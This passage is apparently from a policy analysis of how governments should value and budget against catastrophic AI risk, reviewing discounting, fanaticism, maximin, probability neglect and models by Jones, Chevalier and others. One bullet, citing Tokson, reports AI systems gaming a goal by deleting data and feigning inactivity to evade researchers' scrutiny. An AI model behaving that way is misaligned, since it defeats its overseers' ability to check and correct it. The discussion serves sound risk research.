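Discounting future benefits would limit the size of the possible loss. At 3 percent a year, an endless stream of equal yearly benefits is worth only about 33 times one year's benefit. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* rejects ordinary discount rates for questions of survival because they are far higher than the yearly risk of catastrophe and would give the distant future almost no weight. Its main calculation weights every generation equally over a horizon on the order of a million years, and it uses positive discount rates only as a check. Economists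 can also give future people some weight without letting them dominate the calculation, as Charles Jones does in part of his work on the total budget.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think this argument justifies policies that a democratic government could not sustain. A government that followed it would keep spending to achieve minuscule cuts in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small dangers. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would not keep it in office.

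A longtermist can reply that future people have no vote, so an unpopular policy may still be the right one. Shulman and Thornley answer mainly on practical grounds. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because it already justifies the most effective defences and extra spending brings steeply diminishing returns. This is a judgement, and it does not fully answer the objection. If trillions of lives are at stake, even the small remaining risk is an enormous expected loss, and a committed longtermist would want to spend more.

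Shulman and Thornley also disagree with the reply that longtermists should support the popular measures now and press for more later, or in private. They think longtermists owe respect to their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people who suspect a hidden agenda will shut longtermists out, which would be worse for everyone.

Their compromise is to count future people only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay for them. American agencies already do something similar. The Justice Department has counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the long-run future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, for example on refuges where survivors could rebuild. The sum could grow, because people's views on extinction seem easy to shift. In one survey, 23 percent of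 people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, and the share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The asteroid example and the longtermist calculation raise the same question. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough prize always outweighs a guaranteed benefit, however small the chance of winning. Multiplying probabilities by values is fanatical whenever the values have no upper limit.

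The case against fanaticism is that it leaves people open to absurd demands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks for a victim's wallet and promises to come back with an astronomical reward. The victim does not believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until, even multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, it is worth more than the wallet. A ministry that set its budget by the same reasoning would give its money to whoever described the largest catastrophe.

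The case for fanaticism is that avoiding it also has strange consequences. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in a 2022 paper with roughly this argument. A 99 percent chance of saving a million people seems better than saving a thousand for certain. Reducing the chance by another 1 percent of its value and multiplying the number of people by another thousand seems better again. After 2,000 such steps, the chance is about one in 500 million. Anyone who still prefers the original certainty must reject at least one step, and so must hold that a slightly lower chance can outweigh a benefit a thousand times larger. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every theory must accept fanaticism, reject such a step or give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

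If an agency deals with possible losses that have no upper limit by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, its decisions will depend on how analysts divide up the danger. Suppose the threshold is one in a million a year. If an AI catastrophe has a yearly chance of one in 100,000, the agency will take it seriously. But if analysts split it into 20 equally likely scenarios, each has a yearly chance of one in two million, and the agency will ignore all of them. Weitzman likewise thought that treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero was arbitrary.

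Most arguments for AI defences do not depend on fanaticism about the danger itself, because some forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe this century at several percent. But the chance that a particular programme prevents one may be as low as one in 3.4 million a year. A road safety measure also has only a tiny chance of saving any given driver, but it protects millions of drivers and so saves a fairly predictable number of lives. An AI programme with a one in 3.4 million chance would have to run for an average of 3.4 million years to prevent one extinction. An official can reasonably demand better evidence for such a programme than for a crash barrier, even if the expected number of lives saved is the same.

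### Limits an official can use

For a national budget, a sensible cap on the losses counted is the loss of everyone alive in the country, with larger disasters counted at the cap. Spending on future generations can go in a separate line, at whatever amount citizens would support. This year's budget then doesn't depend on an arbitrary guess about the population thousands of years from now.

Willingness to pay also needs a cap. The table applies Weitzman's formula to one person's risk to show the difference a cap makes, assuming a statistical life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption and risk aversion is 2.

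| Chance of death that a policy removes | Payment by simple multiplication, as a share of yearly consumption | Payment allowing for a limited budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000% | 91% |

The two sets of payments start to differ at around 1 in 1,000, so an official should stop using simple multiplication well before the implied payment reaches half of people's income.

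The official should also see the result with and without the most extreme case. Nordhaus illustrates one way to do this with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out how far back to build if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes do not matter to the decision. If it keeps growing, the analysis cannot settle how far back to build.

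The same calculation applies to a programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the losses in the first table of this section. With power 2 or power 1, the programme returns less than two cents per dollar under either cap. With power 0.5, it returns 14 cents per dollar if the cap is $5 trillion and $3.70 if the cap is $3.4 quadrillion. Reporting only the $3.70 would hide that the programme pays for itself only if the tail is very fat and the programme also works against disasters far larger than any on record.

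## Acting on the worst case without weighing its probability

An official who finds the probability too uncertain may be tempted to ignore it and prepare for the worst. The best-known case followed the attacks of September 2001. South China Morning Post's *The One Percent Doctrine*, about journalist Ron Suskind's book of that name, describes a CIA briefing for Vice President Dick Cheney on two Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden three weeks before the attacks. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty".

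### What the one percent doctrine does to a budget

Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 100. The table applies the rule to three threats, with invented numbers.

| Threat | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss a year | Loss counted under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb in a port | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
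| Engineered pandemic | 1% | $3 trillion | $30 billion | $3 trillion |
| Major cyberattack | 40% | $100 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$80 billion** | **$4.1 trillion** |

The total under the doctrine is about a seventh of American output. A defence that removed a tenth of the nuclear risk would be worth $1 billion a year, but under the doctrine its value would be $100 billion, more than the $75 billion increase in security spending that Mueller and Stewart tested.

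The doctrine also distorts the comparison between threats, because it inflates the unlikely ones most. The cyberattack accounts for half of the expected loss but only 2 percent of the loss calculated under the doctrine. Because the doctrine treats both the bomb and the pandemic as certain, it does not help an official choose between them when there is money for only one. It does not cover a threat with a 0.9 percent chance.

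Nobody could consistently treat every threat with a 1 percent chance as a certainty. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration plainly did not treat every such threat that way. On its reading of Suskind, the doctrine served mainly as a reason to ignore unwelcome analysis.

A narrower version makes more sense, in which a small chance of disaster can justify an investigation without justifying the response that a certain disaster would deserve. If there is a 1 percent chance that scientists are helping terrorists to build a bomb that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $10 billion, so an investigation costing a few million dollars is clearly worthwhile. The same is true of investigating a serious warning about an AI system.

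### Experiments on probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the general error probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) draws on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent. Other participants were asked about a $20 penalty instead, and their median answer rose from $1 to $18. The odds had much less effect on what people would pay to avoid pain than on what they would pay to avoid losing money.

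Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He split them into four groups, varying the risk (1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000) and whether the question only mentioned cancer or described it as gruesome and intensely painful. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a repeat of the experiment at Harvard. The table gives the average payments.

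| Risk removed | Chicago, plain wording | Chicago, vivid wording | Harvard, plain wording | Harvard, vivid wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 | $59 | $211 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 | $241 | $250 |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

Standard theory predicts a ratio of about ten between the payments. Every group's ratio was well below that, and the groups that read the vivid wording had the lowest ratios. The payments also imply very high values for preventing a cancer. Paying $133 to remove a one-in-a-million risk implies a value of $133 million per case, over ten times the value of a statistical life (VSL) that agencies use.

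These experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. In Chicago, the difference between the plain and vivid wording was not statistically significant, as Sunstein acknowledged, and some of the Harvard groups had only 13 to 19 students. The answer sheet also limited the ratio. Its highest option was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not offer ten times as much to remove the larger one. A companion experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee has also failed to replicate. With 40 people, it found that a kiss from a film star was more attractive relative to $50 when the chance of getting either was tiny, but a later replication with 7,218 people found a very small effect in the opposite direction. That experiment was about hope and the one with shocks was about dread, so the failed replication does not refute the shock result, but it is a reason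 not to rely on the exact figures.

A better-designed study supports the main idea. In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) asked 82 students what they would pay to avoid side effects such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of medicines, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of gambles in which each side effect was replaced by the sum the student had named. Anyone who weighed both kinds of loss in the same way would have made matching choices, but the students' choices matched in only 55 percent of cases, little better than chance. Many more students seemed to ignore the odds when choosing medicines than when choosing gambles, and to pick the medicine with the milder side effect.

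Fear is not the only reason people neglect probability. They also have little feel for very small numbers. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Sometimes people treat such risks as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying on a car journey was 0.00000025, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. But fear can raise demand for protection well above what the odds justify. In another study, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against death from any cause, including terrorism.

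Government agencies can make the same mistake in formal risk ratings. Mueller and Stewart describe a method the Department of Homeland Security often used to rate possible targets. Officials scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack out of 80, scored the likelihood of an attack out of 20, and added the two. A stadium with full marks for vulnerability and consequences would score 80 even if it had no chance of being attacked. A less vulnerable building certain to be attacked might score 50. Multiplying the two scores would have given the stadium a risk of zero.

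An agency that rated AI threats on a similar scale would rank extinction first, however unlikely it was. That ranking might be right, but the scale could not show whether it was.

Sunstein thinks governments should take public fear into account. Fear is unpleasant in itself and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so a measure that only reassures the public can be worth its cost if it reassures them enough. But he reports that discussing a tiny risk tends to increase people's concern, even when most of what they hear is reassuring.

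### An argument that works in both directions

In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security specialist Bruce Schneier criticises the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that this counts what could go wrong but leaves out the benefits, which are half of the decision. He also argues that it unfairly requires anyone proposing a change to prove that the worst outcome is impossible, and that it rewards ignorance, since the less people know, the more they can imagine.

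His most damaging objection is that worst-case thinking can support any position and its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Planes flying through Iceland's volcanic ash in 2010 might have crashed, but grounding them might have kept organs from reaching transplant patients. Saddam Hussein might have used nuclear weapons if the United States did not invade Iraq in 2003, but an invasion might have set off violence across the Middle East.

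In debates about AI, someone who wants to halt the development of advanced models can point to the risk of human extinction, while someone who wants to speed it up can point to the risk that a hostile government will develop them first. Both outcomes are possible, so possibility alone cannot settle the argument.

This objection is strongest when both choices could end in disaster, and much weaker against a small programme. If a government spends $84 million a year on a testing centre, the worst outcome is usually that it wastes the money, a trivial loss compared with a catastrophe.

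### What maximin recommends

The serious case for precaution relies on maximin, the decision theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table shows five options for dealing with a possible disaster that would cost $1 trillion. All the numbers are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Option | Result if no disaster threatens | Result if a disaster threatens | Worst result |
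|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Certain prevention for $1 billion | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Certain prevention for $900 billion | −900 | −900 | −900 |
| Stockpile for $1 billion that halves the damage | −1 | −501 | −501 |
| Research for $1 billion that prevents the disaster half the time | −1 | −1 or −1,001 | −1,001 |

If the choice is between doing nothing and paying $1 billion to prevent a $1 trillion disaster with certainty, maximin recommends prevention. Few people would object, since prevention at that price is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent. But maximin would also recommend prevention at $900 billion, which is worth it only if the chance is above 90 percent.

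In the last row, strict maximin rejects research. If the research fails, the country loses the $1 trillion as well as the $1 billion it spent, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. Alignment research and model testing are similar, since they make a disaster less likely but cannot rule it out. The stockpile passes because it limits the damage whenever the disaster comes. An official who followed the rule strictly would therefore buy vaccines and refuse to fund AI safety research, which is not what people who recommend precaution intend.

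They could reply that the research is an improvement because it makes the worst outcome less likely. That is true, but the reply relies on a probability, which maximin was meant to do without. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, makes a related point about pandemics. No policy rules out the worst pandemic, so maximin gives no guidance on which policy to choose.

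### When the rule is reasonable

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but thinks it attractive in four situations:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected loss is still large.
3. The losses have a fat tail.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

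In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions, so maximin adds little. The previous section dealt with the third, fat tails. The fourth is the one where maximin could do something that cost-benefit analysis can't. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

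Some writers deny that officials ever face a threat whose probability they can't estimate. Phillips-Robins argues that every choice implies a probability. People may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, so they must think the chance is very small. A government that does nothing about a threat is also acting as if the chance is small.

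Sunstein has replied that choices show what people believe, but that a belief may rest on no evidence. An observer could also work out the probabilities that his two Labradors seem to assign from the choices they make about cars and strangers. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer.

An official who sets a budget has to act as if some probability were true, but that is no reason to trust the number. Total ignorance is rare, though, as Sunstein accepts. Officials can often put limits on a probability or a benefit even if they cannot say where between those limits it lies. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having anywhere in that range. Similarly, the AI programme that removed 10 percent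 of the risk was worth its cost on every forecast.

When the range is too wide for that, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what the country gives up by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require banning it, which is absurd because the country could easily bear the loss. The rule would be sensible if the possible loss were catastrophic and the precaution cheap. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, set similar conditions. He thought it suited people who could not rely on probabilities, cared little about gains above what the rule guaranteed them, and faced alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept.

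Spending comes closer to meeting these conditions than a ban does. A few hundred million dollars is a small sacrifice for a rich country, but giving up advanced AI could mean losing new medicines and a great deal of income. Martin and Pindyck's warning about paying for many defences at once also applies here. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and pays a high price to remove each one. It would soon be poor and have no money left for dangers it knew were likely.

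### The case for applying it to AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues for a maximin approach to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments already act on dangers nobody can measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. If an agency's scientists thought a new technology was probably very dangerous but could not say how dangerous, few people would want the agency to wait for an exact figure.

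Tokson also thinks that the estimates have some basis. He breaks extinction down into steps and looks for precedents for each:

- AI already outperforms people in many narrow fields, which bears on whether it will do so in general.
- Existing systems have pursued goals in ways their makers did not intend. One learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and another pretended to be inactive to escape its researchers' scrutiny.
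- Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate, which suggests what can happen to a less capable species.

He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month.

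Tokson is right that a government does not need to wait for precise numbers. But maximin is most defensible when nobody can estimate the probability, and Tokson spends half the article explaining how to estimate it. If the precedents support a rough figure, an official can use it in a cost-benefit analysis and does not need maximin. Tokson also says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, but in the 2023 survey of researchers, that is true only for the narrower wording of the question.

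He concedes that regulation could be wrong if the benefits of the innovation it held back were likely to outweigh the harms, which is a cost-benefit test.

### Precautions with worst cases of their own

Sunstein (2003) argues that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before they have proof, often gives no direction, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Phillips-Robins gives three examples: research on dangerous pathogens might produce the tools to stop the next pandemic, or it might start one; missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one; and AI might find cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

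Delay can do a lot of harm. Suppose an AI system would help to find treatments that save 100,000 American lives a year, and a pause puts them off by one year. To make up for those deaths, the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in 3,400. The hypothetical $1 billion programme had to cut it by only one in 3.4 million to be worthwhile, a thousandth as much.

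If one country paused AI development while a rival continued with less care, the worst case would still be possible and might even become more likely. This is a strong argument against one country halting alone, but a much weaker one against testing models or paying for alignment research, which need not slow developers much and may produce results that other countries can use.

Some defences create new dangers, as airport queues did when they led some travellers to drive. A laboratory that studies pathogens to design vaccines could leak a pathogen. Before approving such a laboratory, an official should compare the chance that it prevents an outbreak with the chance that it causes one.

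Sunstein adds that worst cases have a counterpart in extraordinary gains, which he calls miracles. Someone who counts a tiny chance that AI ends civilisation must also count a tiny chance that it ends most disease.

### What American law and guidance allow

Congress can fund defences against AI without estimating how likely a catastrophe is, because no court will strike down an appropriation for being poor value. Agencies face stricter legal limits when they impose rules on companies, and those limits depend on the statute that gives the agency its power.

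In 1980 the US Supreme Court set aside a workplace limit on benzene because the safety regulator had not shown that the existing level posed a significant risk. The lead opinion said that the regulator did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be too small to count, while one in a thousand might well be enough. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict lead in petrol while scientists still disagreed about the harm, because a more permissive statute allowed the agency to act against a danger to health. Under a more demanding statute, another appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos products in 1991, partly because the costs were out of proportion to the benefits.

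Sunstein sees such rulings as an early form of protection against probability neglect. But Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. An agency that wanted to regulate advanced AI would therefore need a statute that covers uncertain dangers, along with evidence that the danger is more than conceivable.

From 1978, US federal environmental rules required an agency that lacked important information to describe the worst that could happen and how likely it was. The White House's environmental council dropped this requirement in 1986 and instead asked agencies to examine unlikely catastrophes only where credible scientific evidence supported them. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989.

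Agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, whose 2003 version is back in force. It tells them to run a break-even analysis when important benefits or costs have no dollar figure, and to explain which unmeasured effects matter most and why. If data are missing, an agency can consider delaying the decision, though the circular warns that delay also has costs.

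Testing requirements that cost AI companies $500 million a year would break even if they cut the yearly chance of national extinction by one in 6.8 million. The circular would let an agency present that threshold, but nobody could verify so small a reduction, so the case for the requirements would depend mostly on the agency's explanation of how testing would prevent a disaster.

Phillips-Robins proposed making that explanation compulsory by amending the circular, then in its 2003 version, to require agencies dealing with catastrophic risk to give both a numerical analysis and a written argument. He wanted the numbers because an agency told only to take precautions cannot know which ones to take or how much to spend. He wanted the written argument because a tiny, uncertain probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Most programmes have modest effects, so a claim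 that one will save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim that it will save ten. Agencies should therefore ask for more evidence when the promised benefit is larger.

The circular applies only to regulations, so it doesn't cover research grants or most other spending on defences against AI. Phillips-Robins therefore also proposed an executive order and a set of non-binding principles for all agencies. The order would require each agency whose work bears on catastrophic risk to report every year on the dangers in its field. Each report would include experts' estimates of the dangers' probability and size, how uncertain those estimates are, and what the government could do.

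## How large the total budget should be

The break-even test can show that a programme is worth its cost, but not whether a budget ten times larger would be better. An official setting the total has to find the point at which the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of protection.

The economist Charles Jones looks for that point in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount for COVID-19, so he builds a model to estimate the right amount for AI.

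### Consumption now or safety later

The model has one typical American, who stands for everyone and divides income between consumption and defences against AI. At the end of a period that Jones sets at ten years, AI either kills everybody or it does not, and the danger is over. A dollar spent on defences means less to consume now and a better chance of being alive afterwards. The person should keep adding to the defences until the last dollar would do as much good as consumption. Jones turns that condition into a rule:

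> spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, which means that 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

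In reality, both the effectiveness of spending and the remaining risk depend on how much the country has already spent. Jones therefore adds a formula for the risk:

> risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no defences, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending, and α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. In the main case the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625 percent, and no amount could cut it below 0.5 percent.

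| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
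| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Better defences can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the optimal budget falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent of GDP, because the work is finished sooner.

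Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain numbers, such as a risk from 0 to 2 percent and a removable share from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and it rose to 20.7 percent when he let the risk go as high as 10 percent.

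### When the best budget is zero

The model gives a budget of zero when even the first dollar is worth more as consumption. Approximately, that happens when:

> effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, 0.5 in the main case. Willingness to pay is the amount worth spending to eliminate all the removable risk. Jones values the life that remains after ten years at roughly 120 years of consumption, so removing a 0.5 percent chance of losing it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying effectiveness by the ten years and willingness to pay gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best budget is zero.

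Jones chose 0.5 as a middle value and varied it from 0 to 0.99 in the simulations. The figure isn't based on data because, as Gan noted, nobody has measured what safety research achieves.

### A cost counted once instead of ten times

The model also contains a mistake about time that changes its answer. In the model's main case, people pay 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 158 percent of one year's GDP, to remove two-thirds of the removable risk. But they would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all of that risk, so they should not pay more than that to remove part of it.

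The formula counts the benefits of ten years of spending on defences but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. Jones's own numbers allow a rough check. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Spending it all on defences cuts each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each.

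Counting the cost in all ten years divides the product in the zero-spending condition by ten. In the main case it drops from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget becomes zero. The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's results still hold for risks ten times larger than the ones he assumed. The 15.8 percent budget is right for a 10 percent risk over the decade, and the 8.3 percent budget is right for a 5 percent risk. The simple rule gives 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion, instead of 1.8 percent. A rough recalculation suggests that the best budget would be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulated cases, instead of a third.

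Jones avoids the mistake in his introduction. He takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk and spreads it over 10 to 20 years, which comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year before adjusting for how effective the spending would be.

The corrected model does not show that spending on AI defences is a waste, because its main case makes the very pessimistic assumption that removing half of the removable risk would cost $31 trillion. The table keeps the 1 percent risk and varies only that cost.

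| Cost of removing half the removable risk | Best spending a year | Share of GDP | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's main case) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3.1 trillion | $630 billion | 2.0% | 75% |
| $310 billion | $170 billion | 0.54% | 98% |
| $31 billion | $27 billion | 0.09% | 99.8% |
| $3.1 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.01% | almost all |

For a 1 percent risk, the best budget never exceeds about 2 percent of GDP, because the country should buy no defences if they work badly and needs few if they work very well. In every row but the top one, the best budget is still at least $3.7 billion a year, 370 times the American testing centre's appropriation. The formula assumes that each dollar achieves a little less than the one before, so the table does not apply if alignment research achieves nothing until it reaches a certain scale.

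### What people would pay for certainty

Other economists have arrived at much larger sums. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what share of its consumption humanity should give up, every year for ever, to reduce to zero the probability that AI destroys humanity, known informally as "p(doom)".

- To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction when AI takes over, the answer is 87.5 percent of consumption.
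- To avoid certain extinction 100 years after the takeover, it is 92 percent. For the United States that would be $17.3 trillion a year.
- To avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later, it is at least 10 percent.

These answers depend heavily on how rich the authors expect people to become. They assume that an economy run by well-behaved AI would grow by 30 percent a year. At that rate consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so giving up 87.5 percent of it for ever would delay each level of consumption by about seven years, which is a small sacrifice for removing a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

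Their figures also imply that Americans today consume about 47,000 times as much as a person whose life is only just worth living. If the ratio were 100, the 87.5 percent would fall to about 77 percent. Raising the discount rate to 5 percent and lowering growth to 5 percent a year brings it down to 69 percent. Assuming that people dislike risk more has a bigger effect in the other direction. They use a low value for risk aversion to keep the results conservative. With the values they consider more realistic, people would give up almost everything to avoid extinction, because great wealth would add little to a life that is already comfortable.

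Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but their calculation cannot establish that. It estimates what a guarantee against catastrophe would be worth, and no such guarantee is available. Their figure stays above zero while any risk remains, even if no defence works. Jones accounts for how much risk each dollar removes, so his recommended spending can be zero. Growiec and Prettner's figure is best read as an upper limit on what a complete solution would be worth.

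*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. An official who doubts this can put a lower risk into Jones's formula. Growiec and Prettner mostly assume that extinction is certain if a misaligned AI takes over, so the same official would have to discount their results before using them.

### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

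The calculations so far are based on what people should pay. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025), an economist who discussed Jones's paper, looks at what a government does pay to prevent an extinction. She accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that his evidence shows how governments behave. Agencies apply the value of a statistical life to car and aircraft safety, where a country mostly protects its own people. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home cut their own risk, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. Preventing extinction by AI, however, would protect everyone on Earth, whoever paid for it.

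Asteroid defence has the same feature. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first gave it little money to do so. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier works out the value of a life that this spending implies:

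1. An asteroid that could end civilisation has a chance of about 1 in 700,000 a year of hitting the Earth, and one that could destroy a city has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. The United States covers 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2 percent of the smaller danger. The total is 2.4 in a million a year.
2. She guesses that the programme has halved this. Over ten years, it lowers the risk by 12 in a million.
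3. Across 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected lives.
4. The programme has cost at most $3 billion, which comes to about $0.75 million per life.

Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, ten times Chevalier's figure. Using Chevalier's figure in Jones's condition for zero spending lowers the product from 3 to 0.3, so the best budget would be zero even without the correction for time.

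Paying $0.75 million per life may show only that the programme was a bargain. It shows that the country undervalues protection only if Congress declined to buy more at a similar price. Chevalier assumes that more was available at that price, with each further dollar achieving as much as the last. She grants that the true value would be higher if returns diminish, if the test went better than NASA expected, or if the cost of watching the sky should be included. Her estimate that the programme halved the risk is also a guess. She still thinks spending is probably low by the usual standards.

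In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so public indifference does not explain the low spending. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they want protection but cannot tell whether the government is buying enough when the risk is so small. She thinks this is even harder to judge for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion. In September 2025 she noted that the budgets for 2026 kept asteroid defence and cut spending on AI risk.

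Her other explanation is free riding. Each country benefits from protection that others pay for, so each has a reason to spend too little. The European Space Agency has spent about $398 million on a mission to study the asteroid that NASA moved. Europe's yearly spending per person on asteroid defence is about half of America's, which is roughly in line with European estimates of the value of a life. Other countries spend almost nothing. The problem could be harder to solve for AI, because AI is profitable as well as dangerous. If the United States slowed its own developers, a poorer country might speed up its own to take the business, and the total risk could rise.

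The asteroid figure of $0.75 million a life is a useful check on what a legislature will accept. At that figure, the $84 million testing centre that the Institute for Progress proposed would have to save 112 expected lives a year instead of eight or nine. Saving 112 expected lives a year is equivalent to lowering the yearly chance of national extinction by one in three million.

### Objections from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York

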